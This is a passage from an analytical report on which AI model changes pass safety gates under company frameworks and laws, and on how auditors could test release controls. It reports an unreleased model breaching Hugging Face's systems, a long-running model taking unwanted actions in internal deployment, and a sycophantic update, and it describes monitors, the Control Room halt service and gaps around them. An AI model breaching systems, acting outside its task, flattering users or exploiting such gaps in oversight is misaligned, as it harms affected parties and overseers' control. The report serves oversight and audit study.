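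The developers also decided what to publish. Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it does not usually share so much technical detail. xAI's accounts are much less detailed, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* criticized the continuing lack of outside visibility into how the company controls its model. In Knight's case, the SEC could demand documents and publish its own findings. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, which the public knows only because OpenAI chose to admit it.

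## Which model changes do safety frameworks and laws leave outside the gates?

The faulty releases at xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly changes to models that people were already using, but published AI safety rules focus on new models with dangerous new abilities. In documents called safety frameworks, companies name the abilities that worry them, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commit to testing for them and adding protections before releasing a model that has them. California and the European Union now have similar legal rules. A release gets a full assessment only if it meets certain written criteria, and the developer usually decides whether it does.

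### OpenAI's "plausible chance"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at High, and while it is still developing a model at Critical.

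A full assessment starts with automated tests, and for each one OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, which can include laboratory trials or work by outside experts. If the model has crossed one, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. It then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's top management decides.

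The process applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, including important agents that only its own staff use
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
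- incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" (distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one)

If it is unclear whether a model falls under the rules, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

This is broad and exempts no type of release by name, but a footnote narrows it. OpenAI often distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model (quantizing means storing the weights less precisely so that the model takes less computing to run). Under the footnote, if the original model was below High, the new version will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

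The rule's weak point is the word "unexpectedly". It requires tests only once OpenAI knows that an update is much more capable, which is what the tests would show. If everyone expects a small change, nobody has a reason to test the update. CrowdStrike's exemption for content updates rested on a similar expectation. A short automatic test of every update would close the gap. OpenAI writes that more frequent releases call for tests that scale, but its framework requires those tests only for models it already covers.

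The footnote also exempts less than it did when OpenAI wrote it. In April 2025 the company believed that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks, so almost any smaller version qualified for the exemption. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. Because Astra is not below High, the footnote would not exempt a small model distilled from it. OpenAI would have to check whether an existing Safeguards Report already covered the smaller model's risks.

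OpenAI is changing these rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company disclosed the rewrite on 18 August. Eleven days earlier, it had concluded that Astra might be at Critical. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in September it still applied the April 2025 threshold to Astra.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

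OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, the day before it published this version of the framework. It did not publish a system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks that OpenAI usually publishes with a launch, and told journalists that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists the launch among several steps that worried safety experts that spring. It describes GPT-4.1 as released before its safety report, which suggests that a report was still to come, although OpenAI had said it would not publish one.

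The next day, OpenAI said it would continue to publish its findings under the framework "with each frontier model release", and listed earlier releases whose findings it had published. The list included o3-mini, a small model, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had said GPT-4.1 improved on, particularly at coding. So earlier releases had made the list despite small size or modest ability. OpenAI does not define "frontier" in the framework's rules on scope. Its commitment in the framework to publish results refers instead to "major deployments", which it does not define either.

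The promise to publish findings "with" a release also evidently allowed for some delay. OpenAI's list includes deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, but according to Georgetown Law the company launched the tool on 2 February 2025, before publishing its safety report.

OpenAI's decision has a reasonable defence. The company already offered o1, which was better at difficult reasoning, and the framework concerns only severe harm. If GPT-4.1 could not help anyone do anything dangerous that o1 couldn't already help with, releasing it added little risk of severe harm. The missing card also doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the tests, since a company can test a model without publishing the results.

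But the defence depends on results that outsiders could not see. It also treats capability as the only thing that matters about a new model. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed that a model can behave much worse without becoming more dangerous as the framework defines it. CrowdStrike had determined which checks an update went through by labelling it "configuration data", and OpenAI similarly determined what the public could learn about GPT-4.1 by deciding whether to call it "frontier".

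### Anthropic's reports by the calendar

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on classifying each release in the version that took effect on 8 July. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models' abilities, its protections and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic may analyse similar models together.

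A smaller model or a fine-tuned update is therefore reviewed even if nobody calls it "frontier". But a model that Anthropic releases the day after one Risk Report's coverage date might not be reviewed until the next report, about seven months later. Many people will have used it by then, so a Risk Report does not work as a release gate.

Anthropic also publishes an analysis of an individual model when it deploys one it considers "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. Suppose a company reviews a model only if it scores at least 10 points higher on some test than the model it replaces, and each update adds three points. No update ever triggers a review, although after ten updates the score has risen by 30 points. If the company instead compares each update with the last model it reviewed, the fourth update triggers a review. Anthropic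 avoids the first problem by comparing new models with those it has already analysed, but it doesn't put a number on "significantly", and it decides when a model qualifies.

An analysis of this kind also covers only models that exceed all earlier ones. Once Anthropic has analysed its strongest model, it can release many weaker ones without individual analyses, however differently they behave, and cover them in the next Risk Report. Anthropic (2026) lists the May 2026 change to these individual updates as a refinement, and the policy has had five versions since February, so the boundary may move again.

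The requirement for outside review is even narrower. Anthropic must obtain a review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar.

### What the laws add

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign the Code to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

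The legal documents cover smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A release could therefore pose a risk that the law covers but that falls below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. However, the legal rules depend on how much computing power went into training, and OpenAI's voluntary framework does not.

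Under the EU rules, a developer writes a Model Report on the risks of each of its most powerful models and updates it when there are reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting those risks no longer holds. OpenAI's examples of such grounds are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also considers every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report.

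OpenAI lists three reasons for not updating a model report: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, or a more capable model is due in less than a month. Skipping the update for the last reason saves paperwork but relies on the launch going ahead, and the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra did not go ahead.

That last phrase refers to an exemption with several conditions. The developer compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause a disaster, and the new model must score no higher on lightweight tests of dangerous ability, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also know of no change in the model's design, abilities, behaviour or protections that would materially raise the risk. It therefore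 has to examine the new model before claiming the exemption, which the footnote in OpenAI's framework does not require.

OpenAI's own arrangements are less firm. Its governance document provides for lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but states that the company "may from time to time" conduct them.

California requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks. Including later training is sensible because otherwise a developer could turn a small base model into a powerful one without reaching the limit.

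California's law requires the largest developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model has been "substantially modified", but it sets no threshold itself. European trading firms have similar freedom to define a "material" change to an algorithm. OpenAI's framework lists triggers for updating a report only for models covered by the EU AI Act, so a reader in California cannot tell from it which changes to ChatGPT would require a new report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach as amended, so it is unlikely to set a threshold either.

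### Seven kinds of change

The table shows how the wording of two company frameworks and two sets of legal rules applies to changes that AI developers commonly make. "Covered" means the change needs some form of risk assessment or report, though not always before the change reaches users.

| Kind of change | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
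|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship | Covered | Covered, with its own analysis if significantly more capable | Covered | Covered |
| Smaller model | Exempt if the original was below High, unless a big gain is suspected | Covered in the next Risk Report | Covered, with lighter treatment if similarly safe | Unclear, since the computing total may fall below the limit |
| Fine-tuned update | Exempt on the same terms | Covered in the next Risk Report | Covered if capabilities change materially | Covered if "substantially modified" |
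| System prompt | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Safeguard setting | Covered if the Safeguards Report no longer fits | Covered afterwards if noteworthy | Covered if it undermines the case for accepting the risk | Unclear |
| New tools | Covered if significant | Unclear | Covered if they materially increase risk | Unclear |
| Internal use | Covered for major advances and Critical models | Covered if the risks significantly exceed earlier ones | Unclear | Covered for the largest developers |

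Several cells are conditional, and the developer usually judges whether the condition is met. Only a new flagship release is clearly covered by all four.

It is unclear in every column whether system prompt changes are covered. Read literally, "any new or updated deployment" in OpenAI's framework could include a system prompt change, but a sentence about tone or length could not plausibly push a model over a cyberattack threshold.

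The strongest argument for leaving prompts and default settings outside the gates is that OpenAI already assumes something worse when it tests a model. It tries to measure the most that a determined attacker could get from the model, so it uses the highest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. If that version cannot help build a weapon, a new prompt or a higher default effort should not enable the public version to do so.

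The argument works only if the test found the model's maximum capability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use it. The argument also does not extend to safeguards. Once a model has crossed a threshold, its safety depends on refusals, classifiers and monitoring as they were when OpenAI assessed them, so loosening a classifier changes part of what made the release acceptable. OpenAI's wording can cover such a change, but only if someone recognises it as significant.

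Anthropic deals with safeguard changes after they happen. If a Risk Report describes a protection, the company commits to keeping to that description or to tracking and reporting noteworthy changes and deviations, including temporary ones. A classifier weakened for a weekend would appear in a later report if Anthropic considered the change noteworthy.

Even a release that the rules fully cover is tested for only a few kinds of harm. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have passed every test in OpenAI's framework, because its fault was flattery, which is not a biological, cyber or self-improvement risk. OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the version of the framework it published ten days before the update's full rollout, and said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

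### Use inside the company

All the frameworks were originally built on the assumption that the danger starts at launch. But AI developers use new models for months before launch, often with fewer restrictions than customers face and with access to the company's own code. Test runs can also be dangerous if a model can act on other people's systems. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems. California sued OpenAI that November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim.

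The 2025 framework covers some internal use, including important agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before any "large-scale internal deployment". For other training runs, if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk, it selects a checkpoint, a saved version of the unfinished model, to assess. Each rule depends on someone judging in advance that the use is large, the agent is important or the model is risky.

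OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

After the breach, OpenAI widened its monitoring. By 18 August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model, and of any use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that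 it is a false alarm.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring that extends to all internal deployments with tools. It also described three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model now needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, including before employees use it. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so it is unclear how often people outside the project team take part.

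Anthropic's policy requires a public analysis of an internal model within 30 days after the company determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. Large-scale, fully autonomous research by a model always counts as significant. The 30 days run from that determination, not from when staff begin to use the model. Anthropic also has a review process before internal deployment, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on it. Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to include reviews of large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research.

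The law only partly covers internal use of models. California's largest developers must assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and regularly send the state a summary. But they don't have to publish a transparency report until they deploy a model to third parties, so the state may know about a powerful internal model long before the public does. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal models "in some cases" but does not list those cases.

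### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a much earlier gate. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be harder to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

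Under the 2025 framework, a training run goes ahead unless somebody has reason to think it risky. Requiring a safety case would make the run wait until somebody has explained why it is safe. But the proposal applies only to "frontier" runs, so its effect will depend on how that word is defined. GPT-4.1 was released without a system card because OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model.

OpenAI's first practical version of the rule has a clearer boundary. By November it required an approved safety case for every research job involving "agentic inference", in which a model acts in steps instead of just answering, as Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports. It enforces control through a central service called Control Room:

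1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses if the answer is no.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room records the job as terminated, and within 35 seconds the model produces nothing more for it.

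If Control Room itself fails, every request is refused. OpenAI put the check at the point where models produce output because research jobs are scattered and change constantly, while the software that runs the models is centralised. A job with no valid number gets no output, even if the number is missing only because a researcher forgot a form. Knight lacked a similar safeguard, a check on the orders leaving its router, whichever server had produced them.

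There are still ways around it. A job with an approved safety case may do something the case did not cover. A research job without agentic inference does not need a safety case, although Control Room can still stop it. These details come from OpenAI's own description of its system, a few days after launch.

OpenAI has found some such problems only once a model was in use. After a model that could work for long periods took unwanted actions during internal deployment, the company added a monitor that could pause its sessions, and replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. The replay was a fair test of whether the monitor would have caught known problems, but employees had to encounter those problems first.

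### The case for exempting some changes

Full assessments take time and money. OpenAI's deeper studies can include trials in a biological laboratory, which no company could run for every edit to a prompt. Monitoring is expensive too. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing it monitors, so a research job that needs 1,000 chips would need about another 200 for monitoring. The company has decided that this is worth the cost for its most capable models. For a minor update to a weak model, the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

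Too many assessments can also make each one worse. Anthropic's first policy required it to repeat evaluations every three months. In the policy's first year, Anthropic missed the deadline by three days and said the extra time had allowed better testing. It then doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That reason is believable, since finding a model's limits takes skilled people who cannot work on two models at once, though Anthropic also has an interest in longer deadlines.

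The need for speed is a stronger reason to exempt some changes than others. In 2024 Anthropic planned to update its safety classifiers regularly, using findings from its monitoring and outside testers. When someone discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's protections, a classifier update that blocks it should reach every server quickly. Loosening a classifier because customers have complained about refusals is less urgent. An exemption for "classifier updates" would let both changes skip the gates. Exempting only updates that block more would be easier to justify, although a filter that is too strict can also do harm, for example by refusing a doctor's question about a poison.

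Many changes also add little risk, which is probably the main reason the exemptions exist. Most fine-tuned updates do not make a model able to build weapons, so reviewing all of them would produce many reports that found nothing. People stop paying attention to a check that never finds anything, as Meta's engineers learned with false alarms.

These arguments support a smaller check for small changes, but not skipping checks altogether. Cost justifies leaving out the laboratory trial, but it is a poor reason to leave out an automated test that takes an hour and costs almost nothing compared with training. Running that test on every update would show a developer which updates had brought an unexpected gain.

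### Evidence that an exempt category is safe

Companies most often have a clean record as evidence, but CrowdStrike's decade of content updates showed that such evidence is weak. The record also omits any faults that nobody noticed.

Fully assessing a random sample of exempt changes would give better evidence. Suppose a developer makes 500 minor updates a year and fully assesses 60 of them. If none of the 60 turns out to have mattered, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of such updates matter, which could still be 25 a year. Getting the figure below 1 per cent would take a sample of about 300, again with none that mattered. The sample has to be random because staff who choose the updates themselves will tend to pick those they already doubt or those that are quickest to test.

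The developer could also try the lighter check on past changes that went wrong. OpenAI could run its version on the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and Anthropic could run its own on the sentence that limited the length of Claude Code's answers. If the check misses a known fault, it gives little assurance about undiscovered ones. Because this method covers only past failures, a developer would also need to introduce new faults on purpose, such as a loosened classifier.

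For severe risks, evidence about a model change should address the worst it could do, since the average effect is a poor guide when one case in a thousand could be a catastrophe. The EU's conditions for a "similarly safe or safer" model are a useful start because they combine test scores with a comparison of the model's design and protections. They would be stronger if the developer also had to compare which tools and systems the model can access, because a new tool that lets a model send e-mail or move money can raise the risk without changing its test scores.

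Evidence about an exempt category also goes out of date when the developer replaces the underlying model. A prompt that has worked well for a year may cause trouble on the new model, so a developer that has shown its prompt edits to be harmless on one model would have to show it again on the next.

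## How can an auditor tell whether the gates cover every release?

An auditor learns little from a random sample of exempt changes if the developer's list of them is incomplete. If someone edits a prompt through a forgotten console, the edit won't be on the list, because nobody decided to exempt it. So before judging whether an exemption is safe, someone has to establish which changes reached users and which of those passed a gate.

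Auditors of company accounts have a similar problem. A sales total is only as reliable as the software that adds it up, so auditors also test IT general controls. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, names three areas of these controls: changes to programs, access to programs, and computer operations. It wrote its rules for financial reporting, but the method needs few changes to work for model releases.

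### Listing the routes and following one change

The auditor starts by listing every way a change can reach users. Interviews alone won't produce a complete list, since people describe the routes they normally use. The access records of the live systems are a better source. Any account that can alter a live server, a settings store or a prompt file is a route, even if its owner has never used it that way. For an imaginary AI developer, the list might begin like this:

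| Route to production | Who can use it | Evidence of a change that does not come from the gate |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Release team | The weight files that each server has loaded |
| System prompt | Product staff | The prompt attached to a sample of live requests |
| Default settings and flags | Product staff and engineers | The settings store's own change history |
| Safety classifier thresholds | Safety staff | The values that the classifier servers are using |
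| Request routing | Infrastructure engineers | The share of requests that each group of servers receives |
| Repairs by hand | Anyone with administrator access | Logins to live servers |

The PCAOB recommends a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. In an AI release, the transaction could be last month's edit to the system prompt. The auditor reads the original request, the reviewer's comments and the test results, then checks that the prompt in live requests matches the text the reviewer approved.

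At each step the auditor asks the person responsible what the procedure requires, and then asks about cases other than this edit, such as who approves a change when the usual reviewer is on holiday, or whether anyone can publish a prompt without a review. The PCAOB values such questions because they uncover missing controls and other kinds of transaction. If an auditor had asked xAI in the spring of 2025 whether anyone could publish without a review, the answer might have revealed the gap that an employee used that May. One walkthrough covers only one route, so the auditor needs to repeat it for each row of the table.

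### Would the gate stop a bad change?

The walkthrough also provides most of the evidence about design. The PCAOB ranks an auditor's tests by how much they usually prove. Asking people ranks lowest and is never enough on its own. Watching them work ranks next, followed by inspecting documents, and carrying out the control again ranks highest.

The auditor should test a model gate at the top of that scale, by submitting known bad changes to a copy of the release pipeline. These could include a prompt line that lowers test scores, a loosened classifier and a settings file with a blank field. If the copy lets any of them through, the auditor has found a design fault without waiting for an incident.

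This only tests gates that exist, and Knight's own reviews had the same limit. The PCAOB suggests that auditors first ask "what could go wrong?" and then look for controls. For each route, the auditor would list the ways a change could hurt users, then look for a check that would stop each one. If a harm has no such check, a gate is missing.

Automated gates take less work to audit because a program does the same thing every time. PCAOB lets an auditor who has tested an automated control rely on that test in later years if the company's controls over program changes still work and the auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed. But PCAOB warns that such a control may depend on separate data, such as the rate table used to calculate interest, or on an assumption that stops being true, such as that a file contains only positive amounts.

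CrowdStrike's validator relied on a definitions file that listed one field too many. An auditor of a model release gate therefore has to check the test questions, the pass mark and the list of models the gate covers, as well as the code. An engineer who can lower the pass mark can let a model through without changing the code.

### Starting from what changed

An auditor cannot tell whether every change went through the gate by sampling approvals. A change that skipped the gate left no approval, so the auditor would miss it even after reading every approval from the quarter. The sample would show only how carefully people fill in approvals.

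The auditor has to draw the sample from a record of production changes that does not come from the gate. If one pipeline both runs the gate and writes the list of production changes, a file that an engineer copies onto a server by hand will bypass the gate and be missing from the list. The auditor can build an independent list from the change histories of the live systems and regular snapshots of what they are running. Snapshots alone are not enough, because nightly ones could have missed xAI's short-lived prompt edit of May 2025.

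The auditor matches each change on the live systems to a gate record, because comparing totals can undercount the changes that have no record. Suppose the live systems show 400 changes in a quarter and the gate has 370 records. The difference is 30, but if the developer approved ten of the recorded changes and never released them, 40 live changes have no record. The best way to match changes to records is to compare fingerprints, which are short codes that a program computes from a file's contents. Any edit to a file changes its fingerprint, so this also catches a change that somebody edited after the reviewer approved it.

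In this example all 370 records match, and the auditor asks the developer about the other 30.

| Explanation | Changes | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|---|
| One approval covered releases in two regions | 4 | The gate worked, but the records should identify each release |
| A written exemption for load-balancing settings | 12 | Staff followed the rule, so the auditor has to test the rule |
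| Emergency repairs that staff reviewed afterwards | 7 | Staff followed the emergency procedure |
| Emergency repairs that nobody reviewed | 2 | The procedure failed in operation |
| Prompt edits through an administrator's console | 4 | The list of routes was incomplete |
| No explanation | 1 | Somebody has to find out who made the change and how |

The gate covered 374 of the 400 changes (93.5 per cent). Nineteen of the other 26 had permission to bypass it. A developer could report this as a good result, since only seven of the 400 changes broke a rule.

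The four prompt edits still deserve the most attention. Nobody had listed the console as a route, so it has no gate, and staff may have been using it for years. The auditor should search earlier quarters for more such edits. The missing gate matters even if all four edits were harmless, because the PCAOB tells auditors to judge a weakness by the error it could let through, whether or not one has occurred. The auditor should also look closely at the exemption for load-balancing changes, however routine they sound, because one such change made Anthropic's misrouting much worse.

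### Fifty-nine clean items

A gate record does not prove that the release was properly checked, because a reviewer may have approved a file without opening it, or somebody may have marked a failed test as passed. Finding such cases takes a person's time, so auditors usually examine a random sample of records.

If an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen changes and finds no gate failures, the auditor can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 5 per cent. If the gate failed on 5 per cent of changes, the chance of finding no failures in that sample would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.85 per cent. A sample of 58 would be slightly too small, because the chance would be 5.1 per cent. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure has to plan a sample of 93.

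In the example, 5 per cent of 400 is 20 changes a quarter. If each of those had a one in 100 chance of causing serious harm, the developer would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one such failure in the quarter and 55 per cent over a year. If only one change was bad, as when Knight's technician missed one server in one release, a sample of 59 from 400 would have about a 15 per cent chance of including it.

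Financial auditors can accept some exceptions partly because ledger errors are limited in size, while the harm from a bad model release has no such limit. The PCAOB notes that a company can generally overstate an account by no more than the amount it has recorded.

A script can match all 400 changes against the gate's records, so the auditor should check every change for a missing record instead of sampling. The auditor can then read the full file on each change to weights or safeguards, where one failure could be severe, and sample the rest. The PCAOB likewise requires more evidence where the risk is higher, and it wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them.

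A quarter without incidents does not show that the gates cover every release. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts; they have to test the control directly.

### Tests that the two failures suggest

Comparing fingerprints across servers would have exposed the server Knight missed, but this check takes a little more care with AI models. A developer may store the same weights in different formats for different chips, so one release can have several valid fingerprints. Identical files can also behave differently, as the dropped-word fault at Anthropic showed, so the auditor should also send the same questions to each group of servers and compare the answers.

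Power Peg and xAI's obsolete instructions were both out of use, but live systems could still reach them. An auditor can ask for a list of retired prompts, flags and model versions and try to call each one, first as an ordinary user and then from inside the company's network. The developer needs to keep some old versions for a rollback, so an old version is a fault only if an ordinary request or a routine update can activate it.

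A rehearsal shows whether a halt and a rollback work. The staff who would be on duty stop the model on a test copy of the service, or for a small share of live traffic, and then restore the previous release. The auditor times both steps, notes who had to give permission, and checks that the old weights came back with their own prompt and classifier settings. Staff should rehearse each kind of halt, because Cloudflare's kill switch failed on a type of rule it had never been tested on. Rehearsals can also disrupt the live system, as Knight's test-data accident of October 2011 showed, so the auditor should confirm afterwards that it has returned to normal.

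Someone should review every emergency change within a few days, because these changes skip checks by design and are usually few. The reviewer can run the skipped tests, ask what the emergency was, and record who declared it. The reviewer can also track the number of emergency changes, since a rise from nine a quarter to 30 may mean staff are using the emergency route to avoid a slow gate. The PCAOB asks financial auditors to pay special attention to unusual transactions outside the normal course of business, partly because managers can use them to override controls.

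### Who could require an audit

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of AI developers. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls for compliance. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report.

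Compliance controls are narrower than controls over every release. The law centres on catastrophic risk and on the safety framework each developer writes for itself, so an auditor could find a developer fully compliant even though its prompt edits go through no gate. But Illinois, like California, requires a transparency report for each "substantially modified" model. To check compliance with that requirement properly, an auditor needs the complete list of modifications, including those the developer judged too small to count.

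California regulates auditors but does not yet require audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for organisations that verify AI systems. From January 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered people from auditing the controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and each report must describe the audit's limitations. A developer sued over harm from its model can use an SB 813 audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case.

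On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare faster. They now have until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for the verifying organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete the main work on the auditor registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In the order, Newsom also asked experts whether the state should place independent auditors inside the largest developers.

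An evaluator working inside a developer could compare production with the gate's records every day and ask about a strange change while the people involved still remembered it. But working so closely with the staff could make the evaluator less independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

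The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released in November, go well beyond the two laws. They would require independent testing, license the auditors, and have the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose them. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, which would in effect require them to rehearse a halt. The legislature would have to pass new laws for any of this to take effect.

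### The White House accord

At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls over their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee.

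According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside assessor is to judge whether the controls "are operating as intended". Read strictly, this covers how the controls operate but not how they are designed, and CrowdStrike's controls failed in their design.

The accord also names no common auditor or single method of testing (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that it does not define who may do the assessments or what independence means. She warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. Under the accord, an evaluator could help design a developer's gates and then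 assess them, which California's auditor law would forbid.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for a board committee to review compliance by the January date. An auditor who starts in late December can assess the design of the controls by then, but will have only a few weeks of operation to test.

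The accord has no legal force of its own. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that such commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That could matter in a negligence case like Delta's against CrowdStrike.

### What AI developers already test

There is little public evidence that AI developers test their release controls as this method requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and related matters. Such a report normally covers how the company authorises, tests and approves changes. But the auditor tests the controls the company has described, and customers usually have to keep the full report confidential, so the public cannot tell whether the tests include changes to prompts or classifier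 thresholds.

A newer service comes closer to testing the models themselves. Desai reports that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, now offer a SOC 2 examination together with quarterly technical tests of agents. These tests would catch some faults introduced by a change since the last round, but they would not show whether that change had passed a gate.

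The developers' own accounts offer a few better examples. When OpenAI replayed past misbehaviour against its new monitor, it was in effect carrying out the control again. An auditor could also test OpenAI's Control Room service in an afternoon, by trying to start a research job without a valid number and then stopping a job that has one. However, Control Room governs research jobs, not changes to ChatGPT.

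No AI developer appears to have published a comparison of its production changes with its gate records. In trading, the FCA found in 2025 that some firms searched for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. An AI developer may well do the same in private, and outside auditors would learn of it before the public did.

### The cost of checking

The usual objection is that all this slows companies down. The strongest evidence for it comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams. In 2019 DORA reported that organisations requiring approval from an outside body, such as a change board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be among the poorest performers at delivering software. It found no evidence that more formal approval reduced the share of changes that failed. The surveys can't show that the approvals caused the poor performance, and some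 of those organisations may have added approvals because their releases kept failing. DORA also studied ordinary software failures, not rare severe ones. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that adding another approval would make model releases safer.

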